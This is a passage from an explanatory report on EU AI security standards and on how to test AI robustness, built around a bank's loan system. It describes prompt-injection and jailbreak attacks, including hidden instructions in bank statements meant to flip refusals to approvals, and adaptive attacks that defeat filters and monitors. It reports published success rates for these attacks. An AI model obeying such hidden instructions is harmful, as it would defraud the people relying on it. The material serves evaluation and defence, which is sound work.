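This structure is sensible because a provider that relies only on prevention has no other protection when the filter fails. But you can't tell from the headings whether the provider must show that any of these measures work.

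Threats to generative AI, including large language models, have a single heading without the five subheadings. The passage is short, since it starts on page 35 and the testing clause starts on page 36. Other parts of clause 10 may also apply to prompt injection, but a bank worried mainly about hidden instructions should read this passage first.

### Tests and acceptance criteria in the draft

Clause 11 covers testing. Its headings cover the points in the life cycle that trigger a test, assumptions about what the attacker knows, resistance to poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality testing, and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers, among other topics. Whether the draft contains levels as well as tests depends largely on clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", and perhaps on clause 5.3, "Required outcomes".

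CEN-CENELEC states in the scope that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The table of contents gives some reason to doubt this. Clauses 11.7, 11.8, 11.9 and 12 all begin on page 39, so the acceptance criteria fill only part of a page. That leaves little room for separate thresholds for each attack and type of system, so the clause more likely describes how providers should set their own. The draft also has no normative references (other documents that a user must apply), so it does not import thresholds from elsewhere.

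Anyone with the full text should check who sets the threshold, whether they must set it before the test, and what happens if the system misses it. If a provider may choose the threshold after seeing the results, clause 11.9 in effect requires only that someone run a test and keep a document.

The principle that lets providers justify alternative measures could have a similar effect. CEN-CENELEC has a sound reason for it, which is that AI security techniques are still developing and some are not available for every type of system. But a company that cannot reach a required level might argue that the technique was not reasonably attainable and record its reasons in the technical documentation. The assessor would then be checking those reasons instead of whether the system reaches the required level. A careful assessor would ask for test results showing how well the alternative resists the same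 attack.

CEN-CENELEC says the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks, which would be true of any security standard. For the bank, this means that a successful attack would not by itself prove that the provider had failed to conform.

### Sorting the provisions of EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the full text of EN 304 223, is free to read and has 72 numbered provisions. The table sorts them by what each one mainly requires or recommends, and counts safeguards such as access controls as processes.

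| Kind of provision | Contains "shall" | Only "should" | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a process or safeguard | 28 | 13 | 41 | Train staff in AI security |
| Keep or share a document or information | 17 | 6 | 23 | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
| Carry out a test | 3 | 4 | 7 | Test the system before deployment |
| Reach a stated level | 1 | 0 | 1 | Withstand attacks, with no figure given |
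| Total | 49 | 23 | 72 | |

Another reader might classify some provisions differently, but none of the 72 contains a numerical pass mark.

The only provision in the fourth row requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI does not specify the attacker, the number of attempts or the acceptable rate of failure, so an assessor could fail the loan system because one hidden instruction out of 10,000 worked, or pass it because it resisted the only one tried.

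Three of the seven provisions on testing are mandatory. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment, operators must test before deployment, and both must re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. The loan company therefore cannot rely only on test results from the supplier of its language model. But it can do all the testing itself, because ETSI only recommends outside testers: companies "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems".

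Some provisions are easy to check, such as the requirement that developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The loan company can compute the hash of a model it has downloaded and compare it with the published one. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the developer published the hash, but the model could still contain a hidden trigger that someone planted earlier.

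Other provisions give the organisation a lot of discretion. Operators must apply controls to the risks they identify, but may take into account the cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". So two banks could use the same loan system with very different safeguards and both conform.

ETSI calls the document a baseline, and it may well get careless companies to list their models, control access and plan for incidents. But an assessor could not rank two loan systems by how well they resist attack from its text alone. TS 104 216, the separate document on assessing conformity, would have to supply the methods and levels for that.

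### Robustness depends on the use

There is no European draft standard for robustness yet, so there are no requirements to sort. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a general standard for robustness would be too vague, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A tester first has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. In the loan system, for example, the detector might have to keep catching about the same share of forged payslips when applicants switch from scans to phone photographs.

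In their account, the relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured how well its model separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change, but otherwise their tests had little in common.

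The comparison shows that researchers choose different tests for similar products, but a general standard could still work by requiring both tests. Someone may attack a tuberculosis classifier, and a kidney cancer classifier will have to process images from new hospitals. The argument against a general standard is stronger for thresholds, because a fall in accuracy that is harmless in one use could be dangerous in another, and one number probably couldn't suit both.

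The JRC called for a small number of general requirements that are also clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues also consider this combination hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies is more flexible. It allows sector-specific specifications, and where a standard cannot cover every use, the Commission expects at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

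One proposal is to have general standards for principles and terms, and more detailed standards under them for each field. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of test methods and benchmarks, which would be quicker to update than a standard. Providers could contribute to it, but their contributions would not be binding. Because providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass, an independent reviewer would have to check what they contribute.

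### A count of 136 security concerns

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) attempts to measure how much vague wording matters. Five researchers went line by line through three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "concern" wherever a company that followed the text as written could end up less secure. They dropped concerns they could not agree on and rated the rest by probability and severity.

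Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the findings, chosen mainly from the more serious ones. The review took them about 65 minutes on average. A concern needed the support of three of the four experts, and the final total was 136 concerns.

The researchers sorted the concerns by cause: processes without enough instructions, ambiguous specifications, unenforceable controls, and weaknesses that could expose data. These categories are more useful to a reader of standards than the total number of concerns. In the British toolkit, for instance, the researchers objected to a recommendation for "appropriate" technical measures against bias because it does not explain what counts as appropriate. They also judged at first that advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to enforce. After talking to the experts, they accepted that a company could prove it had followed the advice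 by documenting the consultation. That would make the advice enforceable, but the record would show an auditor only that the consultation took place.

The total is weak evidence. None of the three documents was written as a security standard, as the researchers acknowledge, and reviewers can find more sentences to object to in a longer document. The ratings are opinions, and the experts checked only part of the list. Some of the figures also conflict. A table lists 78 concerns for ALTAI, while the text gives 28. The abstract puts the share of serious concerns in the British toolkit at 80%, but the table lists 19 out of 30, which is 63%. Above all, the researchers did not test any AI systems, so they could not show that vaguer wording leads to more successful attacks.

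### Fixed thresholds or flexible requirements

Flexible requirements suit the variety of AI systems. A 2% attack success rate may be tolerable if a loan officer reviews every recommendation, but not if the system pays out money by itself. Attackers also change their methods faster than committees revise standards, so a threshold based on the attacks of 2023, when the Commission requested the AI Act standards, would be of little use now. If a threshold is published, companies can also train their products to pass the known test and neglect everything else.

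One argument for fixed thresholds is that they let buyers compare products. Without them, a company that allows hidden instructions to succeed 2% of the time and one that allows 10% can both report that their product "met its acceptance criteria", and a bank that sees only this phrase cannot choose between them. Fixed thresholds also make enforcement easier. To act against a weak product, an authority has to show that it breaks a rule, which is hard when the company can defend almost any result as "appropriate" for its circumstances. Honest companies benefit too, because they know when they have done enough.

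A threshold is meaningless without a test method. A system might let through 2% of crude attacks copied from the internet and 40% of attacks by someone who has studied its filter. If a standard set only the threshold and let each provider choose the attacks, the results would look comparable when they weren't.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the method for everyone and set the threshold separately for each use. The general standard would specify what the attacker knows, what counts as a success, the unit of the success rate and what the provider must publish. A standard for lending, or the bank's contract, would then set the threshold, which the bank can work out from its own losses. If 500 dishonest applicants a year each try one hidden instruction, and each success costs the bank €20,000, a success rate of 2% costs it about €200,000 a year and a rate of 10% about €1 million. These figures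 are invented, and real fraudsters would try more than once, but a bank could defend a threshold calculated this way much better than a general appeal to the state of the art.

The strongest objection to this compromise is that a fixed method also becomes outdated. The standard can reduce this problem by specifying the attacker's knowledge and resources instead of listing attacks, so testers have to use current attacks.

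### Access to the text and to the drafting

A buyer needs to see a standard's requirements to sort them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, a bank can now ask the Commission for the quality management standard, EN 18286, but not for the cybersecurity draft.

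It is much harder to find out who wrote a requirement and why. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that monitors lobbying, asked the European Commission about this in December 2024. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. But under the same code, participants who pass on information that is not in the official minutes may not identify other participants or their employers without consent.

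The organisation then asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of one of the working groups and the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that it did not hold these documents. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, but the online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies dominate the work. The Commission argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The questionnaire does not settle the dispute, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The complainant wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

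If a standard's acceptance criteria contain no number, the committee may have concluded that no test was reliable enough to support one, or companies may have objected to a number that their products would miss. A bank would draw different conclusions in the two cases, but it cannot tell which is true without the committee's minutes.

The organisation's complaint led to the inquiry by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court's ruling covered finished standards. The ruling left open whether the public interest also requires access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Commission maintains that it must refuse access to such material to protect CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

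On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho publicised her request for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She found no maladministration. Her proposals are suggestions, so buyers may not see the cybersecurity group's minutes before its standard comes out.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

ETSI's provision that AI systems must withstand adversarial attacks can serve as an exercise. For hidden instructions in the loan system, a testable version might read:

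> An independent laboratory that knows fully how the system filters hidden text shall prepare 400 bank statements that contain hidden instructions. The provider shall not see the statements before the test. The laboratory shall submit each statement once to the release and configuration named on the certificate. The release fails if more than 8 statements change the recommendation from refusal to approval. The provider shall publish the number that do. The laboratory shall repeat the test with new statements every six months, and after any change to the model, the filter or the system prompt.

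Two laboratories that followed this text could still get different results, because one might employ more inventive attackers. To reduce this difference, the standard could specify the testers' experience and the hours they must spend. The bank set the limit of 8, or 2%, according to how much fraud it can bear, and a bank with larger loans might set a limit of 2 or 3.

The new version is also far narrower than the old one. Specks on a forged payslip, poisoned training data and a change from scans to photographs would each need a separate requirement. A standard written this way would be much longer than ETSI's 16 pages, and the committee would have to revise it more often.

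## Testing robustness by attacking the system

In an attack test, people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave, and the laboratory counts how often they succeed. The count depends on the attackers as well as the system, so a bank that receives only the count can't tell whether a loan system is strong or the attackers were weak. The bank also needs to know how the laboratory ran the test. A sound procedure has six steps: state the threat model, choose the attacker's goal and budget, fix the system's version and configuration, run known attacks, run adaptive attacks, and report the success rates with their unit.

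### Stating the threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often impossible to refute. If the loan company says only that its product is "secure", it can answer any successful attack by saying that it never meant the product to resist that kind of attack.

The main choice is how much the attackers know about the system. In a white-box test, they know everything, including the model's internal parameters. In a black-box test, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box testing better reflects the access most fraudsters have, and the provider does not have to hand over its model. White-box testing gives stronger evidence, because a system that withstands fully informed attackers should also withstand less informed ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that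 the attacker knows how the defence works. The provider may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it can easily replace the secret and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs.

Full access is often impossible for a product like the loan system, because another company may run the language model and keep its parameters private. The laboratory can still demand full details of the filter and the system prompt, and attack the model through its normal interface. This seems the least a bank should accept for a certificate that lasts several years, since those details can leak over that time, for example when employees leave.

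### Choosing the attacker's goal and budget

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Causing any error at all is easier, so resisting such attempts is stronger evidence of robustness. But some errors matter more to a bank than others. Accepting a forged payslip costs the bank money, while rejecting a genuine one mostly takes up a loan officer's time. A test of detectors for lenders should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

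With language models, testers also decide whether the attacker's goal should look harmful. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave their attackers harmless goals, such as getting an assistant that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. Harmless goals can reveal a weakness that harmful ones miss, because a model may refuse to delete files when it detects the danger, yet follow other hidden instructions. They suit the loan system well, because recommending approval is a normal part of its job.

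The budget limits the attacker's attempts, time and computing power. Carlini and colleagues would have testers assume an attacker who takes as long as necessary, but a laboratory has to stop at some point, and when it stops greatly affects the result. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that helps to write software. Hidden instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

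If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would have produced a success rate of about 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. The actual rates rose more slowly, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. A bank therefore can't use the rate for one attempt to calculate the risk from persistent fraudsters. The laboratory has to measure the success rate for several numbers of attempts, and the bank can then use the rate for the number its own fraudsters make.

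### Fixing the version and configuration

The laboratory has to decide whether to test the model or the whole product. Kurakin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models with the safety classifiers and other outside defences switched off. This shows how well the model resists attacks on its own, which is useful to a company choosing a model. But a bank's certificate should be based on attacks against the complete product. Extra tests with one defence removed at a time would show how much the product depends on each one.

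Language models may also answer the same input differently each time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the setting that controls this randomness while attacking a model with 100 harmful requests. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but individual requests' chances of success changed considerably. Two laboratories could therefore agree on the average but disagree about which documents get through. They should record the setting and submit each document several times.

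### Running known attacks and adaptive attacks

The laboratory tries known attacks first because they are cheap. If hidden instructions copied from the internet defeat the loan system, the laboratory can stop before it pays any experts. Known attacks also help check the test itself. They should work against a copy of the system without its defences, and a larger budget should bring more successes. If neither happens, the attackers have probably made a mistake, and their failure against the real product is not evidence that its defences work.

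Adaptive attacks take most of the time and skill. Testers study the particular defence, work out why existing attacks fail, and change them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats resistance to attacks that ignore the defence as a bare minimum. Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each of several defences on one small model averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

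Testers also need to try different kinds of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that even a thoroughly adaptive evaluation can overstate robustness if it leaves out a whole technique. The bank may learn less from twenty versions of one idea than from five different ideas. A practical stopping rule is to continue until doubling the effort no longer produces more successes, though an attack that nobody tried could still work.

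### Reporting success rates

An attack success rate can count attempts, cases or attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models with hidden instructions. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A seller could truthfully advertise that 97% of attacks failed, even though some attacks succeeded against every model.

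Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons of attack success rates to a medical trial that ranks two treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. Two rates are not comparable if one measures the best of many attempts and the other measures single attempts, or if the testers had different goals or judged success differently. Success is easy to judge for the loan system, because the recommendation either changes from refusal to approval or does not. When success means that a text is harmful, testers often use another model to classify the text, and that model makes mistakes.

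When a laboratory runs several attacks, it should count a case as broken if any of them works. Suppose one attack gets 30 of 100 forged payslips past the detector, another also gets 30 past, and 10 payslips are in both groups. Together the attacks get 50 payslips past the detector, although each alone succeeds only 30% of the time.

The report should also say how well the system does its ordinary work. A loan system that refused every application would resist all hidden instructions but would be useless to a bank. *PISmith* (2026) tested eight defences against prompt injection on 13 datasets and found that they could not both resist adaptive attacks and keep the system fully useful.

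### Robust accuracy

For a classifier, such as the part of the loan system that labels payslips as genuine or forged, researchers combine ordinary performance and resistance to attack in one measure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. In symbols:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

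Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is one of n inputs and yᵢ is its correct label. Δ is the set of allowed changes, and δ is one of them. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 only if no allowed change produces an error. For small images, Δ commonly includes any change of up to 8 of 255 levels in each pixel's brightness.

Any practical attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose the detector labels 920 of 1,000 payslips correctly, and an attack finds harmful changes for 300 of those. That leaves 620, so robust accuracy is at most 62%. If a better attack finds harmful changes for 450, the bound falls to 47%. Each harmful change found proves a weakness, but an attack can miss others, so the true figure could be 40% or even zero.

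Testers can't try every change because there are too many. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard for the usual sets of changes, even for a single-layer network, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general. Where mathematical proofs are possible, they give a lower bound instead. The random choice of the 1,000 payslips adds further uncertainty.

Language models have no agreed equivalent of Δ, because a hidden instruction can be worded in almost any way. Testers therefore report attack success rates, which can also understate how vulnerable a system is. If the best attack tested succeeds in 20% of cases, a more skilful attacker with the same access could do at least as well.

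### Defences that failed stronger tests

Many published defences have seemed robust only because their inventors tested them with weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attackers, and none had a mathematical proof of robustness.

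Seven of the nine defences seemed strong because they made the model's gradient useless to attackers. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which indicates how the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Pixel changes that would fool the model still existed, though. The researchers used attacks that coped with the useless gradient and defeated six of the defences completely and one partly, within the threat models that the inventors had chosen. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh.

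The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered by attacks. One remained 47% accurate under attack, and the researchers' results did not contradict its inventors' claims. Strong tests therefore do not defeat every defence, and here they distinguished a moderately useful method from several that had looked better.

Athalye and colleagues also described five warning signs of a misleading gradient, such as simple attacks beating sophisticated ones. Other researchers then used the signs as a pass-or-fail test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence with none of these signs may still be weak. Standards bodies could easily repeat this mistake, because a list of warning signs is much easier to write into a standard than a demand for skilful attacks.

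By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests by their inventors, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them, at least in part. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they made their selection before knowing the results, and nearly all the inventors accepted that the attacks worked.

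The attackers needed no new techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. For a bank, a company's claim that it carried out adaptive tests on its own product is therefore weak evidence, because even honest inventors find it hard to attack their own work with enough determination.

### Attack suites and leaderboards

One response was to test every defence with the same strong attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks for image classifiers. The tester has no settings to adjust, which removes a frequent source of error. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13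 models the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank models. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on results from the models' developers. They exclude kinds of model on which standard attacks are known to be unreliable, such as those that add random noise while classifying. They flag doubtful results, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks. If a submitted attack lowers a model's score, the leaderboard shows the lower score beside the original. The top model in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best-known attack, so other testers had found almost nothing that AutoAttack missed.

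*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It finds that robust models remain noticeably less accurate on ordinary images than non-robust ones. A company that certifies its payslip detector as robust may therefore have to accept more mistakes in everyday use.

A certification scheme could copy the exclusions as well as the attacks. A fixed suite of attacks is trustworthy for the kinds of product experts have checked it on, so a laboratory should send an unusual design to human testers even if it gets an excellent score.

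### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Language-model defences went through a similar period of easy tests, when many developers tried them only on published lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences with attackers who could adapt. The researchers came from several universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

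The 12 defences were of four kinds. Three relied on wording in the prompt that reminds the model of its real task, three on additional training, and four on a separate model that filters out attacks. The other two used a check kept secret from the attacker. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

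Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist hidden instructions, the reported rate was 2% on a standard benchmark, but the new attacks reached 96%. The table gives results for the defences that the researchers added to two general models. An attack counts as successful in a scenario if it worked within 800 queries.

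| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
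| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

A buyer can learn the most from the two columns for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so a laboratory that used only that attack would have given all eight versions the same perfect score. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. The last column also shows that with either Protect AI or PIGuard, Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

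People did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. The best single participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The competition also shows that success rates per attempt can be misleading. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, by a slightly stricter definition of success. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The two challenges probably attracted different people or different amounts of effort, since a filter is unlikely to make a model that much weaker.

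Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences, since the benchmarks and attacks differed between them. They also left out defences that fix the plan of action before the model reads any outside text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The study shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who has studied it, but it gives no reason to think that every possible defence fails.

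### Results from 2026

Much of the later debate concerns defences outside the model. In these, a program with fixed rules decides which actions are allowed, whatever a hidden instruction has led the model to attempt. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have also tested these defences mostly with fixed attacks. When they tested one, Progent, on a small model, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

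They call this a single small-scale result, and it may be weaker than it looks. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, should do at least as well as a general one. If it does worse, the most likely explanation is that it was a poor attack. The result fits the idea that fixed rules are harder to defeat, but no stronger attacker has tested that idea yet.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar but stronger evidence. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter would help the loan company protect its confidential instructions, but not its recommendations,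 because it can recognise a secret phrase but cannot tell from the word "approve" whether a recommendation is correct or fraudulent.

The newest models resist old attacks well. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks that people wrote in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then had a group of AI agents work together on 100 new scenarios, sharing notes about what had worked. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

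| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 76% or 10% of attacks, depending on the attacker and the budget. Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score until an equally capable model attacked it. A certificate that does not name the attacking model is therefore hard to interpret, and it loses value whenever a better model comes out. These figures are for models without their outside defences, so a complete product may do better.

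### ETSI's catalogue of test methods

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report, gives laboratories official guidance on how to generate test cases, decide when to stop testing, and judge whether the system passed. It lists 12 attack techniques for testers with full knowledge of the model and seven for testers with none.

The catalogue provides a useful vocabulary, but it is old for this field. None of its references is later than 2021, most of the attacks it lists were developed for image classifiers, and no heading deals with prompt injection. It also covers only the machine-learning component. ETSI says the component's connections with the rest of the system need testing too, but leaves that to others. For the loan system, the catalogue would help with specks on a forged payslip but not with instructions hidden in a bank statement.

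A supplier could also follow the ETSI document and still choose a weak test. One of the listed techniques, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, is a quick attack that Carlini and colleagues say testers should never use alone. Several of the document's criteria for stopping a test measure coverage, such as the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs have activated. ETSI's reference list includes a paper whose title reports "limited correlation" between coverage and robustness. A buyer who reads "tested with ETSI methods" therefore needs to know which methods the supplier used.

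### Fixed suites and expert red-teaming

A fixed suite is cheap, and any laboratory can repeat it. The bank can compare two loan systems by testing both on the same 400 documents under the same conditions, and the company can rerun the suite after every update. But companies can also train their products on a known suite, and attackers switch to new methods. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) recommends a report which argues that benchmarks do not measure security at all and that AI has no "security meter". This goes a little too far, because a product that fails a fixed suite has a real weakness, even though a pass is only weak evidence of security.

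Expert red-teaming finds weaknesses that a test suite misses. However, it is expensive, the result depends on who takes part and how hard they try, and later researchers often can't repeat it. Most developers of automated adaptive attacks keep their code private for fear of misuse, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who found only one openly available attacker. It broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and their own version broke 6.

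Regular competitions are a partial solution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a competition held six times between late 2025 and August 2026, run by the testing company Gray Swan with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Each round produces new attacks against many models under the same rules.

Automated attackers are also making the contrast less sharp. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but agents in 2026 adapt to a defence on their own. A scheme could keep one such attacker private and run it on every product with a fixed budget. This would make adaptive testing more repeatable, though the scheme would have to replace the attacker as models improve.

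A certification test for the loan system could combine these methods. Every product would first go through a common test suite, part of it unpublished so that companies can't train on it, and only those that passed would continue. Experts with full details of the filter would then attack it for a set number of hours, using the current automated attacker. The scheme could also check each laboratory's experts by giving them a practice system with known weaknesses. If one laboratory finds nine of ten weaknesses and another finds three, a clean result from the second deserves much less trust.

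The scheme would publish the two results separately, for example "0 of 400 documents in the common suite; 6 of 400 in adaptive tests, one submission each, after 80 hours' work by two testers". A combined rate of 6 in 800 would look better but would hide the adaptive result, which is the only figure relevant to a determined fraudster. The scheme could then add the six successful documents to the unpublished part of the suite, so that the next product is tested against them too.

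## Proving robustness mathematically, and what the proof covers

However long testers attack a system, an attack they didn't try could still work. A mathematical proof can rule this out for a narrow class of changes to the input. It shows that the model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one, including inputs produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. For the loan system, the company might prove that the model still labels a particular forged payslip as forged if an applicant changes each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. The two main ways to establish this certified robustness are formal verification and randomised smoothing.

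### Formal verification

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit does a simple calculation with the numbers it receives from the layer before. The network normally takes one input and produces one answer. A verifier is a program that puts a range of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits on the possible answers.

A toy network shows how this works. Suppose an applicant can brighten or darken a forged payslip by an amount x between −1 and 1. The network has two units. The first outputs x if x is positive and otherwise 0, and the second outputs −x if x is negative and otherwise 0. The final score is 1.5 minus both outputs, and a positive score means "forged". The verifier proceeds as follows:

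1. It calculates that each unit's output is between 0 and 1.
2. It combines these limits. The score is at most 1.5 and at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. A negative score would mean "genuine", so this proves nothing yet.
3. It splits the range in two. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0, and the score is again at least 0.5.
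4. Both halves give only positive scores, so no allowed change makes the network accept the payslip.

The first attempt failed because the limits were loose enough to allow both units to output 1 at once, which can't happen. Splitting the range, a method called branch and bound, removes such impossible cases. But a real network has thousands of units or more, and each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time. The best tools reduce the number of splits by using sloping lines as limits, which reflect how each unit depends on the input.

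A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an allowed change that alters the answer) or no result. A bank should count "no result" as unproved, but not as evidence of a weakness.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it also works for networks that are too large to verify. The company builds a new classifier around the old one:

1. It makes many copies of the payslip and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy.
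2. The original network classifies each copy.
3. The new classifier gives the majority answer.

A small change to the payslip barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. With two classes, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

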